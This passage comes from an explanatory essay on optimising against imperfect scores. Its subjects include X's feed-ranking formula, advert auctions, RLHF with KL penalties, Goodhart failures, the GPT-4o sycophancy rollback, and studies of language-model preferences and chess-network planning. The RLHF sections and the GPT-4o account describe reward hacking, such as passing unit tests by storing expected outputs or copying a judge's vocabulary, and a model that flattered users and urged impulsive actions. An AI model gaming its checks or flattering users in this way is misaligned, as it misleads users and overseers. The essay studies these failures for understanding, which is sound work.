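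The ratio describes a trade-off that the program makes, although the users were wrong about the mechanism. If X shows a post to a large group and expects one report and 468 likes, those two terms cancel. The engineers may have chosen −234 only to make a rare signal count, but it still sets how heavily the program penalises a post for an expected report.

Engineers keep adjusting the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of a later release by Mick, an outside reader, traces the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and eventually −55.72. The first two increases were exactly 10 per cent each, which looks like manual tuning. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, and a like had a weight of 0.708 by the last of these releases. The penalty for "not interested" had therefore fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight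 of a like, even though it had grown in absolute terms.

X still hasn't published everything that determines a feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists omissions including Phoenix's live trained parameters, the advert auction and several safety thresholds. Outsiders can therefore read the utility function but can't reproduce the probabilities that go into it. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the company runs it. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

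### Rules before and after the score

The program can't score every post on the network, so it first collects a few thousand candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix finds others by representing the user and each post as lists of numbers and choosing the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A learned score therefore determines which of these posts can be ranked. Hand-written filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

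JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes five adjustments that come after the weighted sum.

1. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the program compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
2. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
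3. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent, and the share never falls below 25 per cent.
4. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
5. It chooses a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts, trading some score for less similarity between them.

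These rules can change the order as much as a weight can. If the user's friend already has a higher-scoring post in the feed, Post A's score is cut to 62.5 per cent of its value, from 0.107 to 0.067, and it falls below Post B.

The weighted sum needs such corrections because it values each post separately. Phoenix predicts reactions to each post without access to the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them for three minutes when a user refreshes the feed. But eight posts in a row from one person are probably worth less to a reader than the sum of their scores. The network can't account for that, so engineers wrote their own judgement about variety into the code.

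After these adjustments the program selects 50 posts, of which the user gets 35. The surplus leaves room for a separate set of visibility rules, which can hide a post or put it behind a warning because of spam, violence or other problems. The rules are stricter when the user doesn't follow the author, so a post can be shown normally to its author's followers but hidden from other users, whatever its score.

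People who post also adapt to the formula, for example by begging for replies. Mick reports that X has started to label such posts and that, according to X's description of the label, the ranking won't count their predicted replies. One of the switches for this rule isn't in the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active.

### Advert auctions

Online advertising uses the same calculation with money as the utility. In a typical auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the platform multiplies the bid by the predicted probability that the user will click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 with a predicted click rate of 1 per cent, and another bids $0.50 with a rate of 5 per cent. The first advert is worth 2 cents per showing and the second 2.5 cents, so the lower bidder wins. Real auctions often add measures of quality and charge the winner less than its bid.

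In advert ranking, the advertiser supplies the value of a click, so the platform doesn't have to choose a weight. The platform can also see its mistakes in its revenue, because when it overestimates a click rate, it gives the space to an advert that earns less than expected. On X, adverts can also change the order of ordinary posts. JOPR found that the default program rearranges posts after ranking so that adverts appear only next to suitable ones.

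### What users said they wanted

A platform can measure whether its weights increase engagement, but it has to ask users to find out whether they value the result. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each one and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

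In the study's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) express the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
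| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

Participants did not prefer the political tweets the program chose. Because the same people judged both sets of tweets, this is direct evidence of a gap between the score and what people say they want. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results. But the study measured immediate reactions to a few tweets, not lasting changes in anyone's politics, and it tested a system that X has since replaced.

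Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each participant said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have contained more posts that agreed with the participant's views.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined how the gap might arise, using the feeds of 715 American users collected in September and October 2024. It compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the posts of followed accounts scored 0.302, while the values that the ranking program promoted from among those posts scored −0.150. This second score was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, though in a replication it was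 slightly positive for Republicans.

The researchers suspect that users who reply to infuriating posts may be shown more of them. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards things that didn't. Under the 2023 weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The evidence for the role of replies is thin, because the researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8 per cent) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment.

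X made no formal response to the study, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation. He wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to such posts, and that X had fixed the problem by giving it a "15x boost" for friends' posts. JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, quadrupling it. In our example, this raises the friend's photograph from 0.107 to 0.257 and leaves the provocative claim at 0.090. The change moves angry arguments with strangers down the feed without lowering their scores. Bier claimed that such posts had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter doubted that figure from experience of the feed.

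Experiments that change what people see suggest a commercial reason why platforms hesitate to go further. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that reduced toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Participants spent about 9 per cent less time a day on Facebook, and saw and clicked fewer adverts there. Across the three platforms, a combined index of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations.

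People can engage less with a platform without enjoying it less. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive dialogue. It exposed people to less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

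Platforms already ask some users what they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many companies predict users' answers to survey questions about posts and use those predictions in the ranking. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But survey answers are far rarer than clicks, so a network has much less data for predicting them.

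X has since put more effort into predicting attention. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced two new models in October 2026, one to predict how long a user will look at a post and another to find posts that people read to the end. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the fact that it apparently didn't predict whether users would pause on a tweet, because people also pause on rubbish they would never choose to share. In the August 2026 code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have.

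## Reinforcement learning against a reward model

X's ranking program uses its score every time somebody opens a feed, but chatbot developers can also use a score during training to change the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training program gives the chatbot a prompt, has it write several answers and scores them with a reward model. The program then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with another prompt.

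### The training objective and its optimum

If the program maximised only the average score, the ideal policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse* and points out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. The paper cites experiments in translation, summarisation and code generation where the text lost fluency and variety.

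Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

objective(π) = average score under π − β × KL(π, base)

A large β makes movement expensive and a small one makes it cheap. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = base(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer, s(y) is its score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/base(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, it becomes

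objective(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short, standard proof.

β determines how much a difference between two scores affects the trained model. If two in three judges prefer one answer to another, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it 0.69 higher. Training to the optimum with β = 1 then doubles the odds that the model gives the first answer rather than the second. With β = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by 1,024.

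For the four invented answers from the first section, the formula gives these averages.

| β | Chance of the flattering falsehood | Average proxy score | Average true value | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.427 | 0.431 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 15% | 0.739 | 0.642 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.831 | 0.579 | 1.75 |
| 0.05 | 79% | 0.958 | 0.184 | 3.54 |

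True value peaks near β = 0.15 and falls as β is lowered further, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in real training runs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains why no setting of β can avoid the problem. When a score is the sum of a true part and a spurious part, each part contributes its own exponential factor, and lowering β strengthens both. At β = 0.1, the falsehood gets a factor of 1 from its true value of zero and a factor of about 22,000 from its error of 1.0, while the good answer's combined factor is about 3,000.

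The optimal trained policy gets the highest average proxy score possible for its KL, but its true value can be lower than that of a policy with almost the same score and KL. With β = 0.12, the trained policy reaches an average proxy score of 0.791 at a KL of 1.38, while choosing the best of 13 answers reaches 0.788 at 1.42. The average true value is 0.623 for the trained policy and 0.741 for best-of-13, because the trained policy gets more of its score from the falsehood. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so how far the falsehood's score exceeds the others doesn't affect it.

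### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(s/β) is the evidence and π\* is the posterior, the distribution that results from updating one on the other. On this view training doesn't look for the best answer. It produces a revised text predictor, which still draws its answers at random. (An expected utility maximiser would have no reason to randomise unless answers tied. The KL term makes a mixture strictly better, which the independence axiom doesn't allow.)

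The interpretation distinguishes between developers defining the wrong target distribution and training failing to reach the right one. It also connects training with run-time methods, which sample from a similar target without changing the weights.

However, developers choose the strength of the evidence in this update by setting β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian reasoning it depends on how probable the observation was under each hypothesis. The falsehood scores 0.2 higher than the good answer, which counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 in its favour at β = 0.2 and 55 to 1 at β = 0.05.

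Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account didn't explain why the average reward in earlier experiments rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This relationship follows from the formula if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimum then shifts the whole distribution up by σ²/β, at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the average reward rises by σ√(2 × KL). Aouad and colleagues' ceiling on true value contains the same expression, and their fitted law held for this kind of policy as well as for best-of-n. Their ceiling implies that a developer with a million comparisons instead of a thousand should only about double the KL allowance.

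In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, and Gao and colleagues found that early stopping worked as well as a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that PPO already limits how far the policy can move in one step, which may be why the KL penalty added little.

### After training, the scorer is usually gone

The finished chatbot normally runs without the reward model. It produces an answer from its own probabilities, and no program code compares that answer with others. The maximiser shaped the product without being part of it, which has practical consequences. Giving the chatbot more time to answer doesn't increase the optimisation against the reward model. But correcting the reward model doesn't help either, until the developers retrain the chatbot. The policy trained at β = 0.05 will go on giving the falsehood 79 per cent of the time even if somebody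 deletes the reward model. (Whether the network itself comes to pursue reward is a separate question.)

The separation no longer holds if developers also use the same scorer to select answers at run time, for example by training at β = 0.2 and then returning the highest-scoring of four answers.

| Method | Chance of the falsehood | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 from the base policy | 4% | 0.648 |
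| Training at β = 0.2 | 9% | 0.627 |
| Training at β = 0.2, then best of 4 | 33% | 0.593 |

Each method clearly improves on the base policy's 0.431, but the two together do worse than either alone. Training makes the falsehood common enough to appear in a small sample, and selection then picks it whenever it appears.

The separation also no longer holds if training continues after release. Developers often restart training from the latest model and measure KL from that model instead of the original. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(s/β) again, so four rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one at β = 0.05.

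| Round at β = 0.2 | KL from the previous round's policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.579 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.372 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.184 |

A developer who watched only the change per round would see the policy settling down and miss that its answers were getting much worse. New judgements between rounds can correct the reward model in time, but Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that every round then needs more human labels and another training run.

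### When the KL penalty can't protect true value

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but their true value is no higher than the base policy's.

A policy can do this by giving extremely high-scoring answers very rarely. Suppose the chance that a base answer scores above t is 1/t³, and that these high scores are errors.

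- If one answer in 100 comes from those scoring above 1,000, the average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL is about 0.15.
- If one answer in 1,000 comes from those scoring above a million, the average rises by about 1,000 or more. The KL is only about 0.03.

In the second case, 999 answers in 1,000 are no better or worse than before training. The formula for π\* does not apply here, because Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would have a KL of about 5,000, so even a small β would rule it out.

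Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true value without limit. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, except that one model's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, despite a KL of 13.35.

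The theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules out the extreme case. Light tails don't guarantee safety if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. The four-answer example has this problem, because its scores never exceed 1 but its worst answer has the largest error. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

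*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the true goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. As a possible remedy, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and so penalises an enormous increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily. For the two policies above, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.03, but Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 27.6.

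Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws like the one in this example. When the divergence has order 2, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues proposed the same linear rule for choosing among answers at run time.

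The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a stronger one to judge the results. Because ordinary reward models seem to have light tails, the experiments created heavy ones by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score didn't rise steadily with the proxy score. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave a smoother and more consistent relationship. These were stress tests and don't establish that commercial reward models have this fault. But the transformation leaves every ranking unchanged, so a benchmark that tests only rankings couldn't detect the fault.

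### Repairing the score before training

Penalties do not correct the reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which answers human experts should label before training starts. A sample of the chatbot's ordinary answers, the obvious choice, will contain few of the rare answers that the reward model overrates.

Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simplified model with one good answer and many bad ones that the judge wrongly scores higher. Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers, which together make up 1 per cent of the base policy's output, and each label corrects only the answer it applies to. Even after 180,000 labels on answers drawn from the base policy, enough errors would almost certainly remain for strong optimisation to exploit. Their proposed method, *envelope sampling*, instead draws answers from a model already trained against the faulty judge and gives extra weight to that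 model's rarer answers. It needs about 20,000 labels for a 95 per cent chance of correcting all the errors.

In tests on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, while labels on the base model's answers didn't. The method still requires one training run against the faulty judge, but the resulting model doesn't have to be released to users.

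### Different optimisers with the same wrong score

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its answers and revising its prompt as ways of optimising against a score. It calculates the results exactly for a case with five possible answers, rather than experimenting on language models. The base policy's average true value is 0.309. Of the two faulty scores, one overrates two rare, poor answers, and the other overrates a worthless answer that the base policy already gives half the time.

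| Optimiser | Rare answers overrated: best true value | Rare answers overrated: final true value | Common answer overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights (KL-regularised optimum) | 0.666 | 0.398 | Declines from the start |
| Best-of-n | 0.680 | Approaches 0.100 | Declines from the start |
| Revising the prompt (limited changes) | – | 0.603 | Falls to 0.042 |

Wahi stopped the training calculation at β = 0.05 but continued selection to n = 4,096, so the final values don't show that best-of-n is more dangerous than training. With a smaller β, training would also approach 0.100. The prompt results depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that a prompt can only shift probability along one fixed direction, by a limited amount. This restriction protected the prompt from the rare errors but not from the common one.

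We therefore can't use distance from the base policy to judge which optimiser is safest. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy at a KL of 0.013 has a larger gap between proxy and true value than any policy in a rival group that extends to a KL of 0.280. When errors are bounded, distance does limit how much optimisation can widen the average gap. If the largest and smallest errors differ by M, the increase is at most M√(KL/2). This limit is loose in the four-answer example at β = 0.2, where it is 0.61 and the actual increase is 0.05.

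### Verifiable rewards and rubrics

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models on *verifiable rewards*, which come from a fixed check instead of a reward model, as DeepSeek did with R1. Some of these runs have no KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites Hu and others, who improved a model's reasoning with only ordinary PPO and rule-based rewards. The paper calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad score without improving the score. Runs without a KL penalty weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument that the method succeeds because of the KL term, not reward maximisation.

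When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) uses this result to analyse repeated rounds of training, with the KL penalty in each round measured from the previous round's model. With β = 1, a model that starts with a 10 per cent pass rate would ideally reach 23 per cent after one round, 45 per cent after two and 69 per cent after three, so extra rounds do no harm if the checker is right.

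But a checker can pass answers it shouldn't. For example, a program can pass a set of unit tests by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. This matters most when the model rarely solves the problem honestly, because under the formula all passing answers get the same boost and keep the same proportions relative to each other. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 9 per cent of the time and cheats successfully 1 per cent of the time. Under very strong training, 10 per cent of its answers will be cheats. If the problem is harder, and the model solves it honestly only 0.1 per cent of the time but still cheats successfully 1 per cent of the time, 91 per cent will be cheats. Real training can depart from these proportions, particularly if the model never produces an honest solution during training.

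For tasks that no fixed rule can grade, such as writing essays or giving medical advice, developers can train a model against a language-model judge with a rubric. The criteria can be inspected, but a learned judge still assigns the marks. Wahi reports a case in which an automatic process revised a commercial system's prompt to satisfy such a judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at that didn't change. This was prompt optimisation, but training a model against the same judge would also reward it for copying the judge's vocabulary.

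Wahi also describes a check for leaked answers. Developers include a few problems whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so honest work should be marked wrong. A pass suggests the system has gained access to the answer key, although it could also be a coincidence or a fault in the test. Restricting access to the answers is more direct than any penalty on the policy.

### The GPT-4o rollback

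In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions included in every conversation) to reduce it. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was in the trained weights, so there was no run-time scorer to correct.

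OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data, and that any use of such data is risky.

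OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could make flattery the more common response. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs feedback, a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the base policy gives each half the time. With β = 0.05, the trained model flatters 17 per cent of the time if thumbs feedback has a 20 per cent weight, and 88 per cent of the time if it has a 50 per cent weight.

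Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training, so the trial was not an independent check. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

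The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Most of these changes concern how OpenAI tests models rather than how it rewards them. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that OpenAI never promised in its later account to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward and keep it only for assessment. OpenAI still described this data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

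## Preferences and planning inside the trained network

Developers who wrap a search around a reward model know where the system compares options because they wrote that part. On a rival account, the optimisation that matters comes from training, which may leave preferences and plans in a network's weights without anyone designing them. A chatbot could then pursue its own goals even if it runs without a selector, search tree or reward model. Researchers have looked for such goals by asking language models what they prefer, by altering the internal activity of networks that play games, and by measuring how a reasoning model's errors vary between attempts.

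### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers repeated the questions and put the options in both orders.

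They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the predicted chance is 84 per cent. The method resembles the fitting of a reward model, but here the language model is the judge.

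The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent.

Besides ranking outcomes consistently, larger models valued gambles at closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes, as expected utility theory requires. A *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, could predict an outcome's utility, and the probes worked better on larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and that developers should examine and change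 those values directly.

### How much depends on the question

Critics object that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues accept that the order of the options matters, but interpret this as a sign of indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" to a choice between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Treating "always A" as a tie made the utilities fit much better across a wide range of models.

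The better fit supports this interpretation, but the example doesn't distinguish indifference from the lack of a settled preference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000, no single sum would equal the car's value to it. Its preferences would then be incomplete, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't allow.

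*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models choose two additional answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. "Equal Preference" is a tie, which completeness allows, but "Depends" gives no ranking. Some of the decisiveness in the original experiment may therefore come from a prompt that didn't allow these answers.

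The evidence on wording is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, in different phrasings, with different labels and after long passages of software code. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. Other researchers found larger effects:

- *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers to a survey about values varied greatly with the order of the answer scale and the type of response requested. Their preferences between cover letters also varied with the presentation of the question.
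- *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 dilemmas in two languages. The probabilities of their choices moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six choices flipped, although some differences between models stayed the same.
- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tested preferences among numbers, names and cities. It concludes that the choice of prompt can activate or suppress each preference.

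These findings can all be true. In a list that runs from receiving a parrot to saving a child's life, most of the gaps in utility are wide, so the overall ranking can stay largely the same even when a change of wording reverses many close choices. A correlation also stays the same if every utility doubles, so it is a poor measure of the size of the gaps.

The size of the gaps matters for the paper's most alarming result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

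U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is the exponential of the gap in b divided by a. A rate of ten to one needs a gap of 2.3a, and halving that gap cuts the rate to about three to one without changing which country ranks higher. The question is also ambiguous, because a model may treat the options as two pieces of news and not as a choice about who dies. One reader reran the published code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with options that stated who would die as well as who would live. The preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker.

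In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used money to test the size of the gaps directly. Six models judged what a described user would pay, so the study shows how consistent the models' valuations are, not what the models themselves prefer. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and both cost $300. If the model is then asked how much more the second flight could cost before the user stopped preferring it, the answer should be $50.

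The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 12.5 per cent they clearly favoured opposite offers. Ford and colleagues also fitted a single set of dollar values to all the answers. The typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. They didn't put the same questions to people, who are also inconsistent about money. A program that maximised these fitted values would still make some choices that depended on how its designers had phrased the question.

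### Consistent answers without a motive

Even if a utility function fit a model's choices perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model computes a utility when it acts. Suppose a model answers every forced choice by picking the outcome that people on the internet describe more warmly. Because this ranks outcomes by a single number, the answers would be transitive and a utility function would fit them very well. But the model might never use that number when writing an essay or repairing software. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem likewise shows that preferences meeting its axioms can be represented by a utility function, not that the agent computes one.

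The probes don't settle the matter either, because they show only that the network's activity contains enough information to predict its stated preferences, not that the network uses this information to decide what to do. *Do LLMs have desires* points out that people show what they value by working harder for it, and that a model choosing between two options has no opportunity to do so.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave models that opportunity. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and four types of outcome, such as people saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, so the original finding of consistent answers held up in newer models.

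They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome taken from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the results without seeing the prompts. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt.

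| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do the best possible work, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance across 8,400 pairs. The appeal for better work improved quality even when the prize was funding for a children's hospital, so the models had not been doing their best work. This counts against the explanation that a maximiser might have worked as hard as it could for either outcome, since saving fewer people is still better than saving none. The results for harmful causes show that the models took the prize into account, though this may reflect training against harmful requests rather than the fitted utilities.

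The models in this experiment may have regarded the sponsor as fictional, and writing quality is only one way a preference could affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In a best-of-n selector, the reward model's score clearly affects behaviour, because the program uses it to choose the answer.

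### Planning in networks that play games

Games allow a more direct test, because researchers can change what a network represents and see whether its move changes.

Strong play alone is weak evidence of planning. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games. The chess engine Stockfish had scored the legal moves in each position, and the network learned to predict those scores. At each turn, a program used the network to score every legal move and played the highest-scoring one, without searching any later positions. The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

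The program code still contained a maximiser to compare the legal moves. But most of the computation had moved from search during the game to training on Stockfish's searches, so this is a case of amortised optimisation. We can't tell from the rating whether the network evaluates future moves internally or recognises good moves by their pattern.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined that question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's method, with its tree search switched off. The network has a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution, then copied the values for one square from the altered run into the original.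 If the network still finds the right move, the values for that square didn't matter much.

For many puzzles, the important squares included the one where the player's second move would land, after the move the network had to choose and the opponent's reply. Replacing the network's values on that square damaged its choice far more than replacing those on most other squares. In positions with a single best line of play, a small probe could also predict that second move with 92 per cent accuracy. Replacing the values gives stronger evidence than the probe, because it shows that the network's choice depends on information about a later move. It doesn't show that the network compares many possible futures, as a tree search does.

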